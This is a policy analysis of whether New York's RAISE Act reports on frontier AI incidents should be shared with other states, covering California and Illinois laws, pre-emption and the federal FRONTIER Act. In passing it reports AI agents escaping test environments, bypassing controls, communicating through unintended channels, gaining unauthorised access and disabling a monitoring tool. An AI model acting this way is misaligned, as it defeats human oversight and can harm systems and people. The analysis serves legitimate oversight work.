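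A developer's lawyers may help to assess a dangerous model, and their advice is normally privileged, meaning that an opponent cannot demand it. The developer could lose that privilege by including the advice in a summary for DIGIT, because the RAISE Act has no clause that preserves it. Section 5111 would not restore a privilege lost before DIGIT uploaded the summary. Developers can avoid this problem by giving DIGIT the facts and test results without their lawyers' advice.

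## What other states would gain and what could go wrong

Even if every legal and technical step worked, New York's reports would often repeat what California and Illinois already had, because those states have their own frontier AI laws. Officials in the other 47 states would learn far more from the reports but have less power to act on them.

### California and Illinois already have most of it

The three reporting systems are closely related. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act borrows heavily from California's SB 53 and takes effect on the same day as New York's law.

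| | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency-management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency-management agency |
| Where officials may send incident reports | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
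| Express power to pass on summaries | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

All three laws require large developers to summarise, normally every three months, any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois won't require published frameworks or audits until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the Act doesn't delay the summaries.

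California would gain from New York's incident reports mainly because New York's reporting deadline is 12 days shorter. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists this among the key differences that remained after New York's amendments. The advantage is smaller when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, because California requires developers to warn an appropriate authority of such risks within 24 hours.

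Sharing copies could also help California if New York read "deceptive techniques" in their shared definition more broadly. California decided that the Hugging Face hack fell below its reporting threshold. If DIGIT demanded a report in a similar case, it could send California a copy of a document that California had not thought it could require.

Illinois would gain little. Developers there have the same 72 hours to report an incident and must write to two offices, so DIGIT's copy would usually arrive after the original. The copy would add something only if DIGIT had used its rulemaking power to require more detail, such as the cause of an incident, because the Illinois Act has no equivalent clause. Sharing summaries would also create a new disclosure risk, because the New York copy would be less clearly exempt from public records requests than the version the developer had already filed in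 Illinois.

Both states could still check the reports they receive against New York's copies. A developer might tell DIGIT that an agent "bypassed a control" and tell Illinois that it "behaved unexpectedly". An official who saw both reports would know to ask the developer about the bypassed control.

New York would probably get nothing in return. The California and Illinois laws let officials pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which in context almost certainly means agencies of the same state. Neither law mentions sharing summaries. Both also require officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sharing, whereas New York's Act only allows DIGIT to consider them. Unless some other law lets them share, California and Illinois would need to amend their laws before they could send anything to New York. That is unfortunate for New York, because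 employees in those two states have legal protection when they report a danger and may reveal things that are not in any developer's filing.

### What California's first year shows

California's system is the only one of the three with a record to examine, because SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Ziosi and colleagues note in their November report for the Carnegie Endowment that several risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

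The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective policies by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring developers to supply evidence about the risks.

The first year was disappointing when judged against that aim. The best-known incident of 2026 fell outside the reporting duty, and the public learned about it from the companies involved. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argued afterwards that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, according to Pho. Newsom had vetoed it two years before. In September the governor ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

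The order led to recommendations in November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Most of these changes would presumably need new legislation.

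If there were dozens of such incidents, New York's identical definition would probably exclude most of them, and other states would not learn about those through Narayan's channel. A wider definition would help other states more than a faster way of sending reports. If California widened its definition before New York did, California's reports would be the most useful to share. Lawmakers rewriting SB 53 could add other states to the list of recipients at the same time.

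More reports would also mean more work. Ziosi and colleagues say that how officials sort incident reports by urgency is one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years. They also want California to strengthen the wider field of model evaluation. Contributors to the report have since taken jobs on both sides of the system, with Michael Chen at the Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic.

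Better evidence should come soon, because California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce anonymised, aggregated reports on incidents every year from January 2027. New York's first such report is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 2029. A state unsure whether to request New York's confidential filings could read California's figures first.

### What officials elsewhere could do with a report

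Suppose that in spring 2027 a developer loses control of an AI agent, and the agent disrupts a water-treatment plant in Indiana and makes several people ill. The developer reports the incident to DIGIT, which sends a copy of the report to Kentucky, a state with no frontier AI law.

Kentucky's emergency managers could start work without a new statute, because preparing for disasters is already their job. They could ask water companies to check who has remote access to their equipment and to be ready to run it by hand. Other possible targets include power grids and financial systems, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions in its account of the dangers that SB 53 addresses.

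Many of the people who need the warning work outside government. A confidentiality agreement might stop officials from telling a private water company why it should check its systems. DIGIT could avoid this by attaching a two-sentence warning that recipients may pass on to anyone.

Kentucky's officials would find it much harder to make the developer stop running the agent. A governor's emergency powers may cover roads and buildings in Kentucky, but they would be a weak basis for ordering a company to shut down servers in another state. Even California, which already has a frontier AI law, is proposing an explicit shutdown power. Kentucky would need legislation too, and a court might still doubt that the power reached beyond the state's borders.

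Kentucky has the most freedom in protecting state computer systems, because it owns or rents them. Its technology staff could install security updates, disconnect vulnerable equipment and, if the contract allowed, suspend the state's use of the developer's products.

Governments have reason to worry about their own systems. Herbosch cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal when discussing incidents that OpenAI may not have reported to European regulators. But New York's four-field form doesn't require a developer to name the software an agent exploited. Kentucky's staff might know that an incident had affected a water plant but not know what to fix, unless the developer agreed to answer their questions.

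**Consumer and criminal enforcement.** Kentucky's attorney general could not enforce the RAISE Act, but every state has a law against deceptive business practices. Suppose the developer had advertised that its agents never act without human approval, but told DIGIT that they had twice acted without it. The report would give the attorney general a reason to open a consumer-protection case and demand documents under Kentucky law.

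Kentucky would find it harder to bring a case over a model that only the developer's staff use, because the company may have told consumers nothing about it. Criminal charges could also be difficult, because computer-crime laws generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and engineers who lost control of an agent may not have expected the attack. Kentucky would need a new statute to punish a developer simply for poor testing, or for failing to tell the state about an incident.

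The terms of sharing could also limit how a state uses a report. If DIGIT had sent the report for safety purposes only, the attorney general might have to build the case from other evidence.

**Drafting a law.** Many states are interested. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press article from June, Levy (2026) reported that legislators were returning with narrower bills after governors blocked broader ones. Levy also reported that some of the bills covered what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of laws and bills up to June 2026, includes pending proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also warns that states disagree on definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation.

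New York's reports could help settle some of those disagreements. A legislator choosing a damage threshold would benefit from knowing how many real incidents a $1 billion threshold would miss. But DIGIT would receive few reports of incidents below New York's threshold, so the legislator could not estimate that number well from its files. An agency that had promised to keep the reports secret also could not read a summary of them aloud at a hearing. For this purpose, California's public recommendations and aggregated figures may be more useful than any confidential document.

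States without a law already benefit from the three that have one. According to an analysis from the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University, many frontier developers will likely follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If they do, a safeguard that a company adopts for New York will probably protect people in Kentucky too. If New York shared its reports, other states would also learn what happens when those safeguards fail.

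### Nobody has to investigate

In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, published by Lawfare, LaRoche (2026) argues that the three state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. This criticism applies to every report the proposed channel would carry.

Evidence from an AI incident can be easy to lose. Investigators might need the commands an agent ran, its messages to other agents, the exact version of the model and its safeguard settings. A company that updates its models every few weeks may routinely overwrite some of this. Narayan describes how the agents in the Hugging Face incident found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended. Records of the approved channels alone would not have included those conversations.

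The Illinois audits will fill only part of the gap. An auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with the section of the Act on frameworks and related duties. Because a framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, the auditor could check whether the developer followed its own procedure. But the reporting duty is in a different section, and the auditor does not have to find out why a particular incident happened. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years, but the Act sets no such period for incident records.

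In August, California's legislature passed two bills on outside scrutiny of AI, and Newsom has signed both. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. These laws could increase the number of people able to investigate an incident, but they do not by themselves guarantee that the evidence will still exist.

LaRoche's argument weakens the case for wider sharing, because ten states reading the same half-page report would be no closer to knowing whether it was true. Sharing could still help a little by preserving evidence. In American civil cases, a party must generally preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If DIGIT told Indiana's attorney general about the water-plant incident on the day it received the report, that office could immediately write to the developer and ask it to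 keep everything, including logs that might be gone a month later.

DIGIT could do more by using its power over post-incident information. For example, a rule might require developers to send a fuller account within 30 days and keep the underlying records for a fixed period. The records requirement would be more open to challenge, because the Act mentions extra reporting and publication but not the preservation of evidence. Developers could also promise in their frameworks to keep records, and New York would then require them to honour that promise.

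### Earlier warning, comparison and less paperwork

The best reason to share the reports is that an attack in one state may soon be repeated in another. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already occurred, so a report comes too late for the first victims but may come in time to protect others. If an AI agent has learned to break into one brand of water-treatment controller, every state that uses that brand would benefit from hearing about it within hours.

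Sharing would save other states little time when a developer discloses an incident as quickly as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, and more when a company stays quiet. But DIGIT could warn them by telephone, so early warning is a better argument for using the sharing clause than for using a financial platform.

A stronger reason for the platform is that it would let readers compare summaries. A single summary that describes a risk as "low" is nearly impossible to judge. Someone reading summaries from ten companies over a year could notice that one company had stopped mentioning a test, or that several had seen models evade the same kind of monitoring. DIGIT will have all the summaries whether or not it shares them, so other states would mainly add readers. Biologists at a state university might notice something in a discussion of weapons risk that a financial regulator in Albany would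 miss.

Companies can use different tests, scales and terms, and DIGIT would have to address those differences before the reports could be compared reliably. A common template would help with this more than adding another 20 readers.

Sharing New York's reports would prevent almost no duplicate filing today, because California and Illinois require their own filings and a copy from New York would not satisfy either law. Illinois lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated, but it has no such option for another state's rule. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary concluded that the California and New York laws are similar enough that developers have so far avoided the substantial extra burden that advocates of a single federal rule had predicted.

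Sharing reports could avoid many duplicate filings if many more states passed laws. Ten large developers filing quarterly summaries in all 50 states would produce 2,000 filings a year, compared with 40 if every state relied on New York. Other legislatures would have to accept New York's copy instead of demanding their own, either by passing new legislation or by deciding not to legislate. Every state would also depend on one office in New York and on that state's law remaining in force.

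### Leaks and security weaknesses

Each new reader adds to the risk of a leak, and only some have enough use for a report to justify that risk. Indiana's water regulator has an obvious use for a report about an Indiana water plant, but an official in a state with no plan to act on it adds risk without benefit. New York could send urgent incident reports widely and limit summaries to a few states that have explained how they would use them.

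Some reports would be dangerous to share even with careful recipients. Models can now find software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. An incident report that described one of these flaws before the maker had fixed it would show readers how to attack everyone who used the product.

DIGIT can reduce this danger by separating the warning from the explanation. Once Kentucky knows which equipment to disconnect, it can usually do so without learning how the attack worked. DIGIT could send the technical details after the maker released a fix, and only to officials who needed them. This would be slower and require someone at DIGIT who could tell a harmless detail from a harmful one.

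### Less candid filings

Sharing could also change what developers write. A summary for one office in New York might mention that an unreleased model twice disabled a monitoring tool. If the company's lawyers expected dozens of attorneys general to read it, they might advise deleting that sentence and reporting only that the risk remained low. Because the Act does not specify what a summary must contain, the deletion would often be legal. New York could then get worse information than if it had shared nothing.

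The most serious objection to sharing summaries is probably that a wider audience could make companies less frank, although nobody can test this until developers start to file. Experience in Europe shows that an unclear duty may leave regulators uninformed. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, under the European Union's AI Act. Herbosch suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason, both in that case and in the Australian breach. These cases concern whether companies report at all, so they do not show that a wider audience makes companies less frank.

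There is also some evidence that developers will accept closer scrutiny. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI's view that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". This is only mildly reassuring, because publicly supporting a stronger law is much easier for a developer than giving 50 governments a written account of its own failures.

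New York could offer developers an agreement under which receiving states would use summaries to prepare for danger but not as evidence against the company. Developers could then be frank with less risk, but states would give up the consumer-protection cases described above. The agreement makes sense for summaries because much of their useful detail is voluntary. It would be harder to defend for incident reports, because the law already requires them and somebody has often been hurt. A rule listing what every summary must include would be even better, because New York would then depend less on developers' goodwill.

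### Too few people who can read them

A summary with little detail is of limited use to an expert and almost useless to an official who has never worked on AI. Most states would start with very few experts, and even DIGIT has only begun to hire. A state that received a warning and didn't read it could be worse off than if it had received none, since it might later have to explain why it did nothing.

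Small states could address this by relying on larger ones. DIGIT, perhaps with help from a few states that had hired specialists, could send a one-page note explaining what an incident meant and what a water company or a hospital should check. Kentucky would then need one official who knew whom to call, rather than a team that could evaluate a frontier model. General advice that revealed nothing confidential should raise few legal problems, but a note that repeated details from a filing might raise some, because the sharing clause does not mention DIGIT's own analysis.

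### Secrecy from the public

If the plan worked well, officials in dozens of states would know about dangers that their residents did not. John Bailey, who wrote the October report for AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. A confidential channel provides only some of that benefit, because it lets governments check what a developer has told them but leaves out customers, journalists and outside researchers. Once officials everywhere had access, they might also feel less need to push for publication.

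Some secrecy is justified because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But a year after the developer has fixed the flaw, it would usually be safe to tell the public what happened, which model was involved and what the developer changed. DIGIT could write a rule requiring developers to release those facts after a delay.

The public should also be able to judge how well the sharing works. DIGIT could publish quarterly figures on how many reports it had sent, which states had received them and how many recipients had taken any action. Those figures would not reveal trade secrets and would show fairly quickly whether other states were using the reports.

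## Federal law and other ways to share reports

Congress could end developers' duty to file reports with New York, which would leave the state with little to share. It could also make Narayan's channel less necessary by having a federal agency collect the same reports and send them to the states. The legislators who wrote the RAISE Act expected eventual federal rules and included a procedure for accommodating them.

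### When a federal report can replace New York's

Subdivisions 8 to 10 of section 1422, in the New York State Senate's text, let a developer meet New York's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. DIGIT adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The reporting standard must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
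2. A developer declares to DIGIT that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. Meeting the federal standard then counts as complying with New York's reporting deadlines, and failing to meet it violates New York law.
4. Whenever the developer sends federal authorities an incident report that the standard requires, it sends DIGIT a copy at the same time.

DIGIT must revoke its regulation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. The standard would probably stop qualifying if a federal agency extended the standard's deadline from 72 hours to 30 days.

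The procedure does not apply to internal-use summaries because it replaces only the duties in subdivision 3, which concerns incidents. The duty to send summaries is in subdivision 2, so a large developer would have to keep sending them to DIGIT even if a federal agency received identical ones.

New York could learn more from the federal copies than from reports made under its own rules. If the designated standard covered every loss of control, including those that hurt nobody, DIGIT would receive reports of incidents that the RAISE Act's definition excludes. But a developer could avoid this by not making the declaration and reporting to New York only under the narrower state definition. It is also unclear whether DIGIT could share the extra reports with other states, because the sharing clause covers "critical safety incidents" as the Act defines them. DIGIT could argue that it can, because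 subdivision 9 uses the same term for the federal filings.

California's equivalent clause also covers only incident reports, while Illinois's extends to frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. The law firm thinks these clauses weaken the case for implied pre-emption, in which a court finds that a federal law overrides a state law even though Congress did not say so. The clauses would not protect the states from express pre-emption, in which Congress writes the override into the statute.

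### Where pre-emption stands

By early December 2026, no federal law had overridden the RAISE Act, but the Trump administration had spent a year trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

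The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the president, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. But an agency can override state law if Congress has given it that power, though the FCC would have to find that power in communications statutes.

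The White House has also asked Congress for a national standard that would displace state laws imposing "undue burdens", in a March 2026 framework reported in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would leave general consumer-protection and fraud laws in place but stop states from regulating AI development, which it describes as "an inherently interstate phenomenon". That reasoning counts against New York's reporting duties, but it also helps explain why officials in other states would want the reports.

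In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack, they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

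The November elections then gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. They won at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects a sharp increase in both state and federal AI legislation.

Any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, while the administration prefers a light approach. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Based on WilmerHale's numbers, Democrats would need at least 34 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators. A compromise seems more likely to become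 law, perhaps one that gives Democrats stronger safety rules and the president limits on state laws.

The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes first. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The details may change, and developers will almost certainly have to start filing with New York before Congress decides.

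### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The July version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive much the same documents as DIGIT. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers would normally send summaries on internal use every three months.

States would lose the power to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" may not protect laws already in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which became the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as examples of the laws the clause targets.

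New York's rule requiring copies of federal reports would probably be preempted too, because it is a state incident-reporting requirement. The procedure in subdivisions 8 to 10 would therefore help only if Congress left the states some authority.

In return, officials in every state could get the reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries. They could also sue developers that broke the reporting rules, for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Kentucky's attorney general, who cannot enforce the RAISE Act, could use the information to bring a case under the federal law. The federal government could intervene in that case, and if it sued over the same violations, Kentucky's case would have to wait.

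The reports would also cover more incidents, because the bill defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face incident under that definition. The summaries would also come from more companies, because a company would count as a large developer with only $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A well-funded laboratory with modest sales could qualify while falling far below New York's revenue threshold.

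The bill's main weakness for other states is that the opt-in depends on federal regulations. Attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to" rules that the under secretary "may" write, and the bill sets no deadline for writing them. If the under secretary never wrote them, attorneys general might have no way to join. The bill also sets no deadline for forwarding a report, and it doesn't give emergency managers or DIGIT their own access.

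The copies also might not stay confidential. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but its section on incident reports and internal-use summaries has no matching exemption. Existing federal exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably protect much of the material. But the section on incident reports and summaries does not override state records laws, so a copy in Utah could raise the same questions as one that DIGIT had sent.

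The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The under secretary would also have 180 days to set up the reporting system, so if the limits on state law took effect immediately, developers might have nobody to report most incidents to for up to six months.

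The bill would make an exception for states' rules on what AI they buy and use, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A state could therefore try to make incident reports a condition of its software contracts, though a developer might argue that this amounted to a reporting duty.

### Reports New York already holds

Ending a developer's duty to report would not necessarily stop New York from sharing what it had already received. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's limits on 1 July 2027, effective that day, a developer could stop sending summaries to DIGIT, but DIGIT would still have the one it received on 31 March.

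DIGIT could probably still send that summary to Ohio. The clause, as the sponsors summarise it, bars states from imposing obligations on developers, and forwarding an existing document imposes none. The bill's definition of transparency supports this reading, because it refers to disclosure "by a developer", including to a state. The RAISE Act's exemptions from New York's public records law should also remain in effect, since they govern what state agencies may withhold and require nothing of developers.

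Those files would quickly become less useful, however. A summary filed in March might describe a model that the developer had replaced by September, and DIGIT would receive nothing about the new one. DIGIT could ask developers to keep filing voluntarily, but those filings might have less protection. The exemption for incident reports covers those submitted "pursuant to this section", and a journalist could argue that a voluntary report made after pre-emption did not qualify.

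Congress could go further and restrict what states do with documents they hold, as it already does for NMLS records. A future AI law might forbid states to share reports about unreleased models, perhaps on national security grounds. A court could also order DIGIT not to share a report while a developer challenges the law that requires it.

After pre-emption, an agreement with DIGIT could still cover old files but give states that rely on New York no new ones. States that joined should therefore agree on what happens to their copies if New York's reporting duties end, including whether and for how long they may keep them.

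### Other ways to reach other states

Narayan's proposal has at least six alternatives, and DIGIT could combine several of them.

| Route | Legal authority | Speed | Confidentiality | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial platform | Probably exists in New York, but the operator must agree | Months or longer to set up | Federal protection is arguable, and clearest for financial regulators | Most states, mainly through financial regulators |
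| Direct agreements between states | Probably exists in New York | Hours for one urgent report, months for a standing agreement | Depends on each state's records law | One state at a time |
| Cooperation among attorneys general | Probably exists if DIGIT sends the reports itself | Fast where offices already work together | Exemptions for investigations may help | Potentially every state |
| Interstate compact | A new statute in every member state | Probably years | Strong, if members change their records laws | Members only |
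| Federal clearinghouse | Usually an act of Congress | Up to 180 days to start, under the FRONTIER Act | Uncertain for state copies | Every state that opts in |
| Same filing to several states | Developers can volunteer, but a duty needs new laws | As fast as filing with New York | Developers can claim each state's protections | States the developer chooses |
| Amended RAISE Act | A new New York statute | 2027 at the earliest | Improves protection in New York only | Any state willing to receive reports |

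Direct agreements are the simplest place to start. DIGIT could sign one with a state that had a good exemption and a named expert, then use it as a model for others. It would not have to wait for the financial platform's owner, which has other priorities, to add a new file type. The disadvantage is that DIGIT would have to negotiate and maintain up to 49 agreements, though it would need most of that paperwork for the platform as well.

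State attorneys general already cooperate on cases against companies that operate nationally. They can also demand documents, which would let them follow up on a four-field incident report. DIGIT should send reports directly to attorneys general in other states, because the sharing clause authorizes DIGIT, not New York's attorney general, to transmit them. This route suits incident reports better than internal-use summaries, because developers might be less candid with readers who can sue them.

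A compact is a contract between states that each state's legislature passes as a statute. It could set one confidentiality rule for all members and override their ordinary records laws, which an agreement between agencies cannot do. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to some compacts, but the Supreme Court has largely limited this requirement to compacts that increase state power at the federal government's expense. An agreement to exchange safety reports probably would not need consent, but if Congress did consent, the confidentiality rule could have the force of federal law. A compact would require a separate vote in every participating legislature, which Narayan hopes to avoid.

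The administration could build a modest clearinghouse without Congress. According to WilmerHale, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been working on a centre for sharing information about AI-related security threats with the private sector. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask about the project's progress. DIGIT could probably send the centre warnings under the sharing clause, but a centre for alerts would not need every quarterly summary.

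Developers could send each incident report to several states at once, without going through New York. They could then make the written confidentiality claim that Utah requires. A company might volunteer if it thought doing so would discourage other states from passing their own reporting laws. However, the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to take part, and a state could not compel them without its own legal authority.

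An amendment to New York's law could help the original plan most. It could name other states as recipients, require them to promise confidentiality and let DIGIT share its own analysis. It could also widen the definition of an incident, which no sharing agreement can do.

The bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 is an obvious place for such changes, but the measures StateScoop described on 6 November do not include sharing reports with other states. The bill's independent audits could give New York better information to share, because Ohio would learn more from an auditor's findings than from a developer's own two-paragraph summary. But the legislature would have to add audits to the sharing clause.

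### One federal recipient or several state ones

The best argument for a single federal recipient is that frontier models are a national problem and few governments have staff who understand them. One federal office could hire specialists, compare every developer's reports and combine them with classified intelligence that most state officials are not allowed to see. Developers would have one deadline and one form. CSIS notes that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal framework that reduces companies' compliance burden.

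A federal office could also have powers that a state lacks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. An office with that power could do much more with a warning than one that can only alert a possible target, such as a water plant. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill would rely on outside specialists to assess the largest developers and reserve government intervention for such emergencies.

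But if reports go only to a federal office, and that office lacks staff or gives AI safety a low priority, no other government will have the reports to act on. This is a reasonable worry at present. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to examine how leadership and staffing changes have affected the federal centre that evaluates AI models, and how cuts have weakened CISA. State officials also cannot easily judge what the administration already knows. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration's new framework for AI models was not public, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

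States also have their own reasons to want the information, since they run many of the hospitals, emergency services and computer systems that an AI incident might affect, and they know whom to call. New York can act on a report even if federal officials consider it unimportant, and it can change the questions it asks without waiting for Congress.

Some supporters of federal rules would therefore leave states a larger role. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow pre-emption only in return for a strong federal framework, and only for the functions that Congress had taken over. The Institute for Law & AI, where Narayan was a summer fellow, thought the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act should not pass as written, but said a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

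The stronger case is for making a federal agency one recipient of the reports, but not the only one. The federal government is better placed to analyse the reports and to stop a dangerous model, but states need a way to get them that does not depend on whether a federal official is willing to write a regulation. Congress could provide one by adopting New York's rule that a developer sends the state a copy whenever it reports to a federal agency. The developer would be adding a recipient to a report it already had to write.
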